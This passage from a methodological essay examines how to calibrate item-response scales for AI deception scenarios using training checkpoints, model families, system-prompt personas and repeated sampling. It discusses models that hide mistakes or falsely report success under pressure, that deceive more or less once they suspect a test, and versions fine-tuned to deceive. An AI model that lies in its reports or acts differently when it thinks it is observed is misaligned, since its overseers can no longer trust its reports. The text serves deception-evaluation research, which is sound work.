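That drawback matters only if the checkpoints help to set the item parameters. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) followed six models through their initial training, with between 61 and 94 checkpoints for each and 467 in all. They used none of these checkpoints to estimate the item parameters, which came from 102 other models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They removed any relatives of the six from this calibration set. They also left out fine-tuned and merged models, on the grounds that these form "clusters of highly similar models" that could skew the fit. If a calibration model appeared on the leaderboard at several checkpoints, they kept only the last.

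With the item parameters fixed, each checkpoint's estimated trait value depends only on its own answers, so it doesn't matter that checkpoint 40 is almost the same network as checkpoint 41.

The resemblance between neighbouring checkpoints also helps in judging the method. They should have nearly the same trait value, so any zigzag in the score between them is mostly measurement error. Hofmann and colleagues added up all the step-to-step changes in a model's score and divided by the overall change from first checkpoint to last. A steady rise gives a value of about 1. The value was 19.1 for plain accuracy on 50 randomly chosen items per benchmark, and 6.5 for trait values from 50 items, each chosen to suit the checkpoint's current estimate.

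Scoring still assumes that the item curves apply to the system being scored. A network one tenth of the way through a large training run may have the same trait value as a small finished model yet have learned different things. Hofmann and colleagues provide a partial check. They used scores on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that targets the same ability. With 50 items, the average error was 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for accuracy on random items. So the curves seem to carry over reasonably well for knowledge and common sense.

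### One training run is close to one respondent

Calibrating on checkpoints can push a question's estimated discrimination towards infinity. Suppose a model learns to answer a question a third of the way through training and never forgets it, while its trait value rises throughout. In a table of 80 checkpoints from this run, the column for that question has zeros up to a certain trait value and ones above it, and this perfect split makes the estimate diverge. The same split could occur by chance in a small cohort of separate models, but here it results from taking all the rows from one training run.

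The position of the step shows when this run learned the item. Another run might learn it earlier or later relative to its general ability, and the slope of the item's curve should reflect that variation between runs. With six runs of 80 checkpoints each, a researcher has six switching points for the item. If their spread matches the one implied by a logistic curve with a = 1, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 0.7 logits. Linacre's rule would give 0.09 to 0.14 if all 480 checkpoints were treated as independent respondents.

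In practice, successive checkpoints can get a question right, then wrong, then right again, and these changes give the extra rows some information of their own. But if the training data contained a wrong answer to the question, every later checkpoint may repeat it.

A simulation by Truong and colleagues helps show why shared errors matter. When they replaced right-or-wrong answers with the probability a model gives the correct answer, two respondents were enough for a reliable calibration, while right-or-wrong answers needed 30 to 60 times as many. But each simulated probability differed from the item's curve only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and two points that lie almost exactly on a two-parameter curve are enough to determine it. Real models can stray much further, as Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when they changed places between neutral and induced scenarios. Researchers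 need many respondents to average out such departures, but versions of one model are likely to share them.

### Families on the leaderboard

Fine-tuned and merged versions raise the same difficulty in a less orderly form. A merged model combines the weights of two or more existing models. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used the same leaderboard and the same six benchmarks as Hofmann and colleagues, but kept the fine-tuned models and excluded only merged and flagged ones. This left 6,875 models from 1,355 users, 5,055 of them with results on all six benchmarks, compared with 102 models for Hofmann and colleagues.

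Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge that most users had submitted several models and that many models were fine-tuned versions of others. In the extreme case, the analysis would resemble a test given to "several batches of clones". They warn that this may bias the item parameters. Adding a separate effect for each cluster, the usual remedy in regression, would require further constraints, because the model could not otherwise separate those effects from the trait values.

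As a check, keeping only the latest model from each user hardly changed the distribution of scores. This is weak evidence, because removing even exact copies could leave the distribution unchanged. The check can also leave in models that different users fine-tuned from the same parent. A better check would be to refit the items with one model per parent and compare the item parameters with the original ones.

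Their short benchmark of 858 items reconstructed the full scores of held-out models with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. But they balanced the split by score, not ancestry, so a held-out model could have close relatives in the calibration set. The result supports using the short benchmark on more models like those people upload to that leaderboard.

A model's performance can be partly predicted from that of its relatives. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected 2,934 leaderboard models, about 60% of them fine-tuned or merged. One family, descended from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B, accounted for 143 of these models, of which 62 were fine-tuned and 81 merged. The researchers predicted each model's answers by averaging those of its immediate relatives. Over the whole collection, predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.26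 for a network given each model's size, architecture and type, but not its parents.

Those correlations do not distinguish similar trait values from shared departures from the item response curve. The shared departures are the real threat to calibration, and isolating them would require comparing related models' answers after subtracting what their trait values predict.

The results also varied with the skill. Within the Qwen family, averaging over relatives predicted multi-step reasoning fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation for instruction-following was only 0.18. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following much more than specialised knowledge. Honesty under pressure may be more like instruction-following, since developers train for it directly. If so, fine-tuned versions would be better respondents for deception scenarios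 than for a knowledge test, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Testing whether two models are related

Uploaders do not always state which models theirs was derived from, but comparing weights can show this. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that the units within a network layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so two networks that started from different random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures whether the paired units are in the same order in both models, as they are when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

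Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which gave 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even for a model whose developers had started with a copy of Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

A researcher could use the test to keep one model per family, but Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. When they trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data order, the test correctly found no relation. Yet early in training, the two models' next-word predictions were at least as close to each other as Llama 2's are to those of its fine-tuned versions. For calibration, such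 a pair could be nearly as redundant as a model and its fine-tuned version. The test also needs access to the weights, which rules out most frontier models.

Land and Bikel's rule of dropping models whose answers correlate at 0.8 or more needs only the answers and would catch such lookalikes. But it could also drop unrelated models that agree because they are very good. Using both methods would be sensible where the weights are public.

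### Deception or competence

The wide spread of checkpoints is itself a problem for the deception scenarios. Competence and honesty are already hard to separate in weaker models' scores, and they are much harder to separate in those of early checkpoints, which score 0 because they cannot follow the story at all, whereas a later checkpoint understands the situation and sometimes deceives.

Suppose the model, at every stage, deceives in 40% of the runs in which it understands the scenario. If it understands 5% of the time early on and 95% of the time at the end, its deception rate rises from 2% to 38%. With a = 1.5, the fitted trait value rises by about 2.3, although the tendency to deceive has not changed.

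Misunderstanding also distorts the difficulty estimates. Suppose scenario 5 spreads its threat over ten emails and a checkpoint understands it half the time, while scenario 4 fits in a paragraph and the checkpoint understands it 90% of the time. If the checkpoint deceives in 60% of the runs where it understands scenario 5 and 40% of those where it understands scenario 4, the observed rates are 30% and 36%. Scenario 5 then appears to elicit less deception than scenario 4, even though it elicits more when understood. If the scorer counts every false report as deceptive, early checkpoints may instead appear the most deceptive, because their mistakes are counted as lies.

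No published study appears to have followed deception across checkpoints in this way. The closest evidence is about truthfulness, from Hofmann and colleagues, who followed six models during training. One of them, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful as measured by TruthfulQA, but its estimated ability rose when they scored it with a single trait fitted across all six benchmarks. The fit had in effect favoured the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement, which hid the decline. They went back to fitting a separate IRT model for each benchmark.

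Separate fits would not help with the deception scenarios, because all of them require comprehension. The researcher could instead ask each checkpoint a few factual questions about the scenario, such as who will be replaced and why, and drop the checkpoints that fail. This would remove most of the early checkpoints, and with them much of the spread that made checkpoints attractive. Checkpoints saved after the model has learned to follow instructions would be more useful. A developer could score them on scenarios calibrated elsewhere and watch for a rise in deception, without treating the checkpoints as independent respondents.

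### Versions trained to deceive

Fine-tuning avoids the comprehension problem, since every copy of a capable model can follow the story. A researcher could train ten copies of one model on sets of reports, increasing the share that are deceptive from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. This applies the artificial crowds' method of corrupting training data to honesty. The copies would cover the scale evenly, and the researcher would know in advance roughly where each one belongs.

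But the fine-tuned copies may learn to deceive regardless of the pressure. If one copy lies in about half of its reports in every scenario, another in a fifth, and so on, all five scenarios have the same overall rate of deception and get the same difficulty. With these difficulties, an ordinary model that deceives only in scenario 5 has a predicted deception rate of 20% in every scenario, including scenario 1, where an honest report has no downside. With the original difficulties of 3 to −1, its predicted rate in scenario 1 is 0.4%.

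Ordinary training might produce a tendency that responds to pressure, which would be a different trait from the one the copies vary in. A dozen ordinary models are too few to calibrate the scenarios but enough for a rough comparison. Suppose the researcher runs each one 40 times per scenario. If their deception rates climb steeply from scenario 1 to scenario 5 while the copies' rates stay flat, the researcher should not use the copies to set the difficulties.

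## Treating system-prompt personas as respondents

Researchers outside the company that trained a frontier model usually can't obtain its checkpoints, but they can change its system prompt. Running one model under a hundred personas gives a hundred rows of response data. Every row comes from the same weights, so a scale fitted to those rows describes how one model's behaviour varies with its instructions.

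The main argument for treating personas as respondents is that users encounter the variation between them. Each company that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, so the same model may handle complaints for a bank and sell insurance for another company. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compared models under personality prompts with the same models unprompted, and found that the prompts changed both task performance and safety behaviour. If a model hides its mistakes as an insurance salesman but not as a bank clerk, a safety team that has only a single trait value for the model will miss this important difference.

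Personas also provide the variation in trait values that calibration needs. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire without personas, the answers varied too little for their statistical analysis, even at higher temperatures. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes prompting models with high, medium and low levels of five personality traits to get as much variation as possible. A deception researcher could write personas that range from a scrupulous auditor to a trader who would say anything to keep the job. Running a hundred such personas 40 times in each of the five scenarios would take 20,000 episodes. Because the personas share the same weights, they would count as fewer than a hundred independent respondents.

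### What a row was in the main studies

Most published work with persona rows concerns personality questionnaires, and the best-known studies define a row differently.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models 419 questionnaire items in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Each row contained a model's answers under one combination of a short biography, a phrase introducing the item, and a closing phrase listing the possible answers. The 50 biographies were bland, with details such as a peanut allergy or a fondness for remodelling homes. Combining them with five introductions and five closings produced 1,250 rows per model. The researchers presented each item separately and recorded the answer to which the model gave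 the highest probability, so random sampling caused none of the differences between rows.

Those 1,250 rows contain only 50 personas, each repeated with 25 combinations of wording. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, dropped the wording variations because the earlier study had found that they made little difference. If so, the table holds roughly 50 respondents, each repeated 25 times. If the wording does make a difference, some of the variation between rows comes from the wording rather than the persona.

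The scores were consistent in the larger models trained to follow instructions. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. For the Llama 2 models without such training, the correlation was about zero.

Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas, also made up of a few short statements about a fictional person. Each row of data was one 60-item questionnaire completed under one persona. When people take this questionnaire, the items form five groups, one for each of five personality traits, and answers within a group rise and fall together. The researchers did not find this grouping in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2 when earlier answers were kept in the model's context. Alpha is high whenever the items correlate strongly, whatever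 the reason.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) dismisses this sort of test as irrelevant to a model's capability because even human data often fail it. This is partly fair. On a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable, Sühr and colleagues' human comparison data, from a different questionnaire, reached only 0.71, while GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best. A deception study also doesn't need personas to differ from one another the way people do. But it does need a single trait to account for the correlations between scenarios, and a high alpha is not evidence that one does.

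Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to three GPT models without personas. They ran each model 401 times, at a temperature drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each run, and treated each run as a row. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave identical answers to some items in every run, so the researchers could not analyse its data. For the other two, on the one questionnaire suitable for analysis, the most prominent group of related items consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored ones, where agreeing counts against the trait, so the items had grouped by scoring direction rather than content. Because the rows were repeated runs, this is only indirect evidence about personas.

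A habit of answering towards one end of the scale would produce such a grouping. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured this habit in 56 models, with one row per model and no personas. The habit accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models on a personality questionnaire, compared with 9 to 16% between people. The method computes two averages for each respondent before any recoding, one for the normally scored items and one for the reverse-scored items. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the habit minus the variance of the trait, so a positive value means the habit varies more than the trait.

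The same check would work on a table of personas. In the deception scenarios so far, lying has always meant claiming that all went well, so a merely cheerful persona could score as deceptive. The researcher could add scenarios where the lie is a false report of a problem, such as one made to get out of a tedious task. If the personas that lie most in one kind of scenario lie least in the other, the scale is measuring optimism.

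### How much the wording contributes

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much of the variation in persona data comes from the personas. They took five personas and wrote five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item's wording, and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V). The versions were meant to be equivalent, so only the choice of persona should have changed the answers. Combining them all gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item. They ran these on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using one questionnaire on the five main personality traits and another on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

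For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the five answers. They measured the distance between two prompts by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one prompt's probabilities into the other's. On the first questionnaire, pairs of supposedly equivalent prompts averaged 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart, depending on the model. The task instruction and the option symbols usually mattered more than the wording of the item or the persona.

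The researchers then calculated what share of the total variation each of the five components explained. They define the artifact share as the variation explained by the four components that should not matter, divided by the variation explained by all five. For many items it was above 50%. The persona's influence grew with model size, but some items still had an artifact share above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the second questionnaire, the median item in most models had an artifact share of 80 to 100%.

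An artifact share of 50% is less serious than it may sound, because it combines four components, while the persona is only one. If the persona explains 20% of the variation and each of the other four explains 5%, the share is 20/(20 + 20), or 50%, although the persona has four times the influence of any other component. If all five components were equally influential, the share would be 80%, and changing the option symbols would matter about as much as changing the persona.

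The artifact share also depends on which personas the researchers chose. One of the five was a 28-year-old who enjoys yoga and street photography and puts off financial chores. That description has little to do with psychopathy, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may have had too little bearing on the traits. In the example above, personas twice as far apart would explain four times as much variation, and the artifact share would fall from 50% to 20% with no change in the model.

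All 13 models were small, had reasoning switched off, and gave their answers as next-token probabilities rather than as text. Schwager and colleagues draw no conclusion about proprietary models. Deception scenarios that end in a written report also have no option symbols, which removes one of the two largest sources of trouble. The other, the task instruction, remains, and keeping it identical in every row would hide its influence without removing it. If one phrasing makes scenario 4 sound like a test, every persona reads that phrasing, and its effect becomes part of the scenario's estimated difficulty.

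### The choice of personas sets the discrimination

Even with perfectly neutral wording, a researcher could change an item's discrimination by rewriting the personas. Suppose that each persona has a position t on a raw scale in logits and that the probability of deception in some scenario is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 1)))

An item has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1 on the raw trait scale, t. One researcher writes strong personas, whose trait values have a standard deviation of 2, and another writes mild ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both sets have a mean of 0. Each researcher then rescales the trait values to the usual standard deviation of 1 by replacing t with sθ, where s is the original standard deviation. This changes the exponent in the logistic model from −(t − 1) to −s(θ − 1/s), so the item's discrimination is now s and its difficulty is 1/s.

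| | Strong personas | Mild personas |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on the raw scale | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty | 0.5 | 2 |
| Peak information | 1 | 0.06 |
| Chance of deception, one standard deviation below the mean | 5% | 18% |
| Chance of deception, one standard deviation above the mean | 73% | 38% |

One researcher reports four times the discrimination and 16 times the peak information as the other, although only the scale differs, as with the two groups of models earlier. A researcher can change the spread of a set of personas in an afternoon, whereas the spread of a group of models depends on what developers have built.

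Reliability, the share of observed variance that reflects real differences, changes too. If the error in a persona's raw position is about one logit, roughly what five such scenarios would give, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, for the strong personas and 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20, for the mild ones.

Petrov and colleagues found a contrast of this kind when they gave GPT-4 the same questionnaires under two sets of personas. With 150 generic biographies, alpha reached the conventional threshold of 0.70 on all 13 subscales. With 1,000 profiles made mostly of real people's demographic details, it reached 0.70 on only four. The two sets differed in content as well as in how much variation they produced, so variation may explain only part of the gap. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used personas that differed even less, only in surname and title (Mr or Ms). On one questionnaire,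 these differences had no significant effect on the scores, which leaves almost no trait variance for calibration.

A narrow spread of trait values does not always mean a low discrimination, because the raw slope can vary as well. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, gave one model 1,300 personas matched to the adult population of South Korea and asked about computer and phone skills. The personas' trait values had only 0.62 to 0.73 times the spread of real people's, but on 12 of the 14 items the answers were more predictable than the item response model implies, and predictable answers produce steep curves. Song and Hong cite an earlier study in which model-generated answers gave discriminations far above the human ones. A reported discrimination is the raw slope multiplied by the spread, so readers cannot separate the two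 unless the researcher also reports the spread.

Whatever the spread of the personas, a scenario with twice the raw slope of another will have twice its discrimination, apart from estimation error. A prior can distort this ratio, since one centred on a discrimination of 1 pulls the strong-persona estimates down and the mild-persona estimates up. A better remedy is to take the scale's unit from something other than the personas. The researcher can fix the curve of one reference scenario, as Birnbaum's argument allows, and put zero at the model's position under its default prompt. Both researchers in the example would then report a discrimination of about 1, though the one with mild personas would have a larger standard error.

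### Compliance or disposition

A more basic objection is that a persona scale measures instruction-following. If the system prompt describes a salesman who never admits a mistake, and the model hides a mistake, the model is following its instructions. A scale built on such personas ranks the prompts by how much deception they call for.

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues wrote trait levels directly into the prompts. They described each of the five personality traits at nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers from "a bit" to "extremely". For 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores. Recovering a trait level that is already in the prompt shows mainly that the model understood the prompt. (Prompting a model to a chosen level can still help to set item difficulties,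 but the prompts then act as a measuring instrument, not as a sample of respondents.)

Obedience to the system prompt can also make items look better than they are. Suppose half the personas are told to conceal mistakes, and they deceive 90% of the time in every scenario. The other half are told to report everything, and they deceive 2% of the time. With the two groups at 1 and −1 on the trait scale, all five scenarios get a discrimination of 3.0 and a difficulty of 0.3, which makes them very informative items by the usual standards. But the pressure in the scenarios has had no effect, which can also happen with versions fine-tuned to deceive. In both cases, checking whether deception rates climb from scenario 1 to scenario 5 would reveal the flaw.

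Defenders of personas can reply that steerability, or how easily a prompt changes a model's behaviour, is itself a property of the model. A model that stays honest while playing a ruthless trader is safer to sell to the public than one that doesn't. Models differ in steerability. Between the lowest and highest prompted levels of a trait, the median score differed by an average of 0.78 points for Mistral 7B Instruct and 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B, out of a possible 4. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models' ability to change the personality they mimic raises "big safety and regulation concerns".

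The prompts also affect what models write outside questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the same prompts, then used a separate program to estimate personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average. The models may still have only been following instructions, since a model doing so would follow the prompt in both tasks. Low steerability is not always evidence of a stable personality either, because the smallest models' scores changed least, and those models may have been worse at playing the persona.

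The reply is right about steerability, but a model's steerability is separate from its honesty under the default prompt. Suppose Model A has a trait value of −2 under its default prompt and 2 as a ruthless trader, while Model B has −1 and 0. Model A is more honest by default but much easier to make dishonest, since the trader persona shifts it by 4 units and Model B by only 1. A safety team would want both figures for each model, and the average over a set of personas gives neither. Rescaling each model's personas to a standard deviation of 1 would also erase the difference in steerability, because both models would then have the same spread. Researchers who justify personas as a way to measure steerability therefore need a common unit, which raises the separate question of whether the item parameters hold across models.

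Personas for a deception scale should not mention honesty or lying unless the researcher specifically wants to study obedience, because a prompt that mentions lying tests whether the model obeys. If the prompt mentions only an ambitious salesman, the response depends on whether the model treats hiding a mistake as part of ambition. That response is better evidence of what the model will do when an operator has not thought about honesty.

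### Prompts from real deployments

The spread of a set of personas is no longer arbitrary if the personas are sampled from a defined population. If a developer draws 200 system prompts at random from those its customers use, the standard deviation of the personas' trait levels estimates how much the model's behaviour varies across its deployments. An item with a difficulty of 2 is then two standard deviations above the average deployment. The developer still has to decide whether to weight the prompts by use, since one may govern a million conversations and another only a few.

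No one appears to have published a calibration on such a sample. Companies often keep their system prompts private, so developers are better placed to run one than outside researchers. The closest substitutes are collections of personas that match a country's demographics, like the one Song and Hong used. But those personas describe people, whereas a deployment prompt mostly describes a job, including its tools, tone and topics to avoid.

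Realistic personas can also produce little variation. Among South Koreans aged 60 and over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every question about computer skills, but none of Song and Hong's matching personas did. Changing the prompt, the order of the answers and the information in the personas did not produce the missing low scores. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and likewise got answers that were too uniform and too consistent. More detail may not help much. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received full descriptions of real people, yet its answers explained only 4.4% of the variation left after subtracting each question's average. A deception study doesn't need to match human answers, but these results suggest that prompts that look diverse can still produce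 similar behaviour.

Real deployment prompts would probably cluster at the honest end, which would bring back the problem of scenarios in which almost no respondent deceives. Personas written to vary widely in honesty are better for estimating the curves. A researcher could calibrate the scenarios on those personas, keep the raw scale, and then score the deployment prompts with the item parameters fixed.

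Suppose the scenario in the table has a raw slope of 1 and a raw difficulty of 1, both estimated from the strong personas, and the deployment prompts have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Measured in deployment standard deviations, the scenario has a difficulty of (1 + 1.5)/0.5 = 5 and a discrimination of 0.5. The average deployment would deceive 7.6% of the time, and one a standard deviation below it 4.7%, even though a difficulty of 5 suggests that deception is practically out of reach. The difficulty is high because the deployments differ so little from one another, and most of the risk comes from the model regardless of the prompt.

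These predictions assume that the curve for invented traders and auditors also holds for real customer-service prompts. The researcher can test this by running 20 deployment prompts 40 times each in that scenario. The curve predicts about 65 deceptive reports in the 800 runs. If the runs produced 200, the researcher would have to recalibrate the scenario on prompts more like those in use.

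## Treating repeated samples from one model as respondents

The easiest way to fill the table is to fix the model, the system prompt and the settings, run every scenario a thousand times, and give each run its own row. Unlike persona rows, which at least have different prompts, these rows differ only in which tokens the sampler picked.

The case for treating repeated samples as respondents is that they show how often one model would give a particular answer under identical conditions, which researchers testing humans can only assume. Separate sessions share no memory, so if a model deceives in 300 of 1,000 runs of scenario 3, its estimated probability of deceiving there is 0.30, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. This estimate needs no assumptions about other models.

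Developers often want to know that probability. Every conversation with a deployed model samples from the same weights, so a deception rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 deceptive reports in a million.

Separate sessions also ensure local independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that a lack of memory between questions does not guarantee local independence when the respondents are different models, because answers to two items that reward the same narrow trick will still be correlated. With one model under one prompt, every run starts with the same grasp of the trick, and the sampling randomness is independent across sessions.

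Some researchers already treat repeated runs of a model as separate respondents. Peereboom and colleagues did so with personality questionnaires. Takayama and Shimizu describe a medical ethics study by Ebara and colleagues that used repeated runs of four language models as simulated respondents alongside three physicians.

### How much the runs vary

Repeated samples from one model often give the same answer, even though sampling is random. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* tested frontier models on clinical ethics dilemmas and found that each model's decisions were nearly deterministic across repeated samples and rewordings, even where a panel of physicians disagreed.

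Song and Hong had their model answer three times for each of 200 personas, at temperature 1 and with each item in a separate request. Differences between personas accounted for about 95% of the variance in the trait estimates. Repeated answers for the same persona varied only 34 to 38% as much as the curves calibrated on people implied. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) examined whether one model's answer probabilities could stand for a single test-taker or for a group. According to Song and Hong's summary, the 18 models it tested were overconfident, and adjusting the temperature only partly corrected this.

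The rate also depends on the sampler. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open models a factual record, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and measured the probability of each answer before sampling one. Many samplers discard improbable tokens, and the false answer was still available after this filtering in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. About one in five sampled answers was false in those cases, and the rate was zero in all the others, however many times the model ran.

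Temperature has a more regular effect. When a single token settles the answer, temperature divides the logit (the log-odds). A deception rate of 12% at a temperature of 1 corresponds to a logit of about −2. At a temperature of 0.5, the logit is −4 and the rate is 1.8%. At a temperature of 2, the logit is −1 and the rate is 27%. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* includes temperature in its item response model as the scaling parameter of the curve. If the trait scale stayed the same, halving the temperature would double every item's discrimination.

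### One rate per item

Repeated runs of one model give only a success rate for each item, which is not enough to fit a two-parameter curve. All the rows have the same trait value θ, so the data determine the curve's height at one point but not its slope. For example, a success rate of 12% implies only that a(θ − b) ≈ −2, where a is the discrimination and b is the difficulty. Both a = 1 with b = θ + 2 and a = 2 with b = θ + 1 satisfy this.

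| Discrimination | Difficulty | Rate for this model | Rate for a model one unit higher | Rate for a model two units higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | θ + 4 | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 1 | θ + 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | θ + 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The three curves fit the runs equally well but give widely different predictions for any other model. A million runs would estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point but still give no reason to prefer one curve over another. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* proves the general condition that the data can determine the rank order of the trait values and item parameters only if the respondents do not all have the same trait value.

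Repeated samples from one model don't even determine the order of the difficulties. Suppose the model deceives in a second scenario 4.7% of the time, a logit of −3. If that scenario's discrimination is 4, its difficulty is θ + 0.75. This is lower than the first scenario's difficulty in all three rows above, even though the model deceives less often in the second scenario.

A researcher can rank items by difficulty using the one-parameter model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally. The ranking simply follows the language model's failure rate on each item, but it can be useful. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, collected 150 sets of answers to 20 algebra questions from each of six language models and fitted the one-parameter model. The difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from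 people's answers. The correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4, 0.18 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Llama 2. One model's failure rates may therefore not resemble the difficulties for a wider population, and a researcher cannot tell whether they do from that model's runs alone.

Software will often report nonzero discriminations anyway. The usual fitting method assumes that trait values vary across rows with a standard deviation of 1, and infers the discriminations from the correlations between columns. With separate sessions the true correlations are zero, so every discrimination should be zero. But with 40 runs, a correlation between two columns has a standard error of about 0.16. Two scenarios with deception rates near one half and discriminations of about 1 would produce a correlation of that size, so chance alone can make two scenarios appear to discriminate reasonably well. With 1,000 runs, chance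 correlations still correspond to discriminations of about 0.4.

A log-normal prior makes this harder to notice because it rules out a discrimination of zero. If the program lets discrimination fall close to zero, the difficulty estimate becomes extreme. At a discrimination of 0.1, for example, a scenario with a 12% rate has a difficulty of 20 standard deviations. Takayama and Shimizu had this problem even with thousands of models, and they interpret difficulties cautiously where discrimination is nearly zero.

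To check whether the slopes reflect real differences between rows, the researcher can shuffle each column separately and refit, because the pairing of runs across scenarios is arbitrary. If the slopes stay about the same size, they came from noise or the prior. If they shrink, the rows differed in some way the researcher had not modelled. The provider may have updated the model halfway through, or the settings may have varied, as in the study by Peereboom and colleagues, who drew a new temperature for each run.

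### Several scenarios in one context

Runs of one model can have different trait values if each run goes through several items in a single context. Suppose the five deception scenarios become five days of one simulated working week. Monday's output is still in the model's context on Tuesday, so an early event, such as adopting a plan or suspecting a test, can affect all the later reports in that run.

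Suppose that in half the runs the model comes to suspect a test early on, and then deceives 5% of the time in every scenario, compared with 45% in the other runs. The columns now correlate at about 0.21. If the two groups of runs are at −1 and 1 on the trait scale, each scenario has a discrimination of 1.4 and a difficulty of 1.1. These values are reasonable and more data would confirm them, but the trait is how unsuspicious the model was in that run. Such a scale might help a developer detect when a run has gone wrong, but it would not show how this model compares with others.

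Shkolnikov's experiments provide the clearest evidence that sampling can create a lasting state. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model then had the same transcript, and hence the same internal state, so no run could have stored a different choice from the others. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over the ten options. Later answers agreed with a sampled choice in about 99% of cases if that choice had entered the transcript.

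Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 plays a trader who receives an insider tip and then reports to a manager. On this account, once the model has written something that avoids disclosure, those words influence its later statements. This is plausible, but a guessing game is very different from a trading scenario, and 99% is probably an upper limit on how often a vaguer commitment would persist.

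Only text that differs between runs can make their trait values differ. Every run's context contains the questions, so their effects are common to all rows. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch. When the batch size rose from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its scores about as much as asking five questions at once.

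So a model's reading of the situation can shift all its answers together. But if every run with 20 questions reaches the same reading, the shift changes the difficulties and adds no correlation between columns. The same goes for question order. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), swapping one pair of questions changed the answer rates by 0.39 in opposite directions. With a fixed order that effect becomes part of the items, whereas a new random order for each run would make the rows differ. (Salecha and colleagues found that randomising the order hardly affected their result.)

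Imposing a stance is another way to see how much a single stance can matter. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models the same questionnaires with instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression, and estimated trait values with an item response model. On ordinary rating scales, the trait estimates differed greatly between the two instructions. The differences were substantially smaller when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements.

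### Do runs differ in whether they suspect a test?

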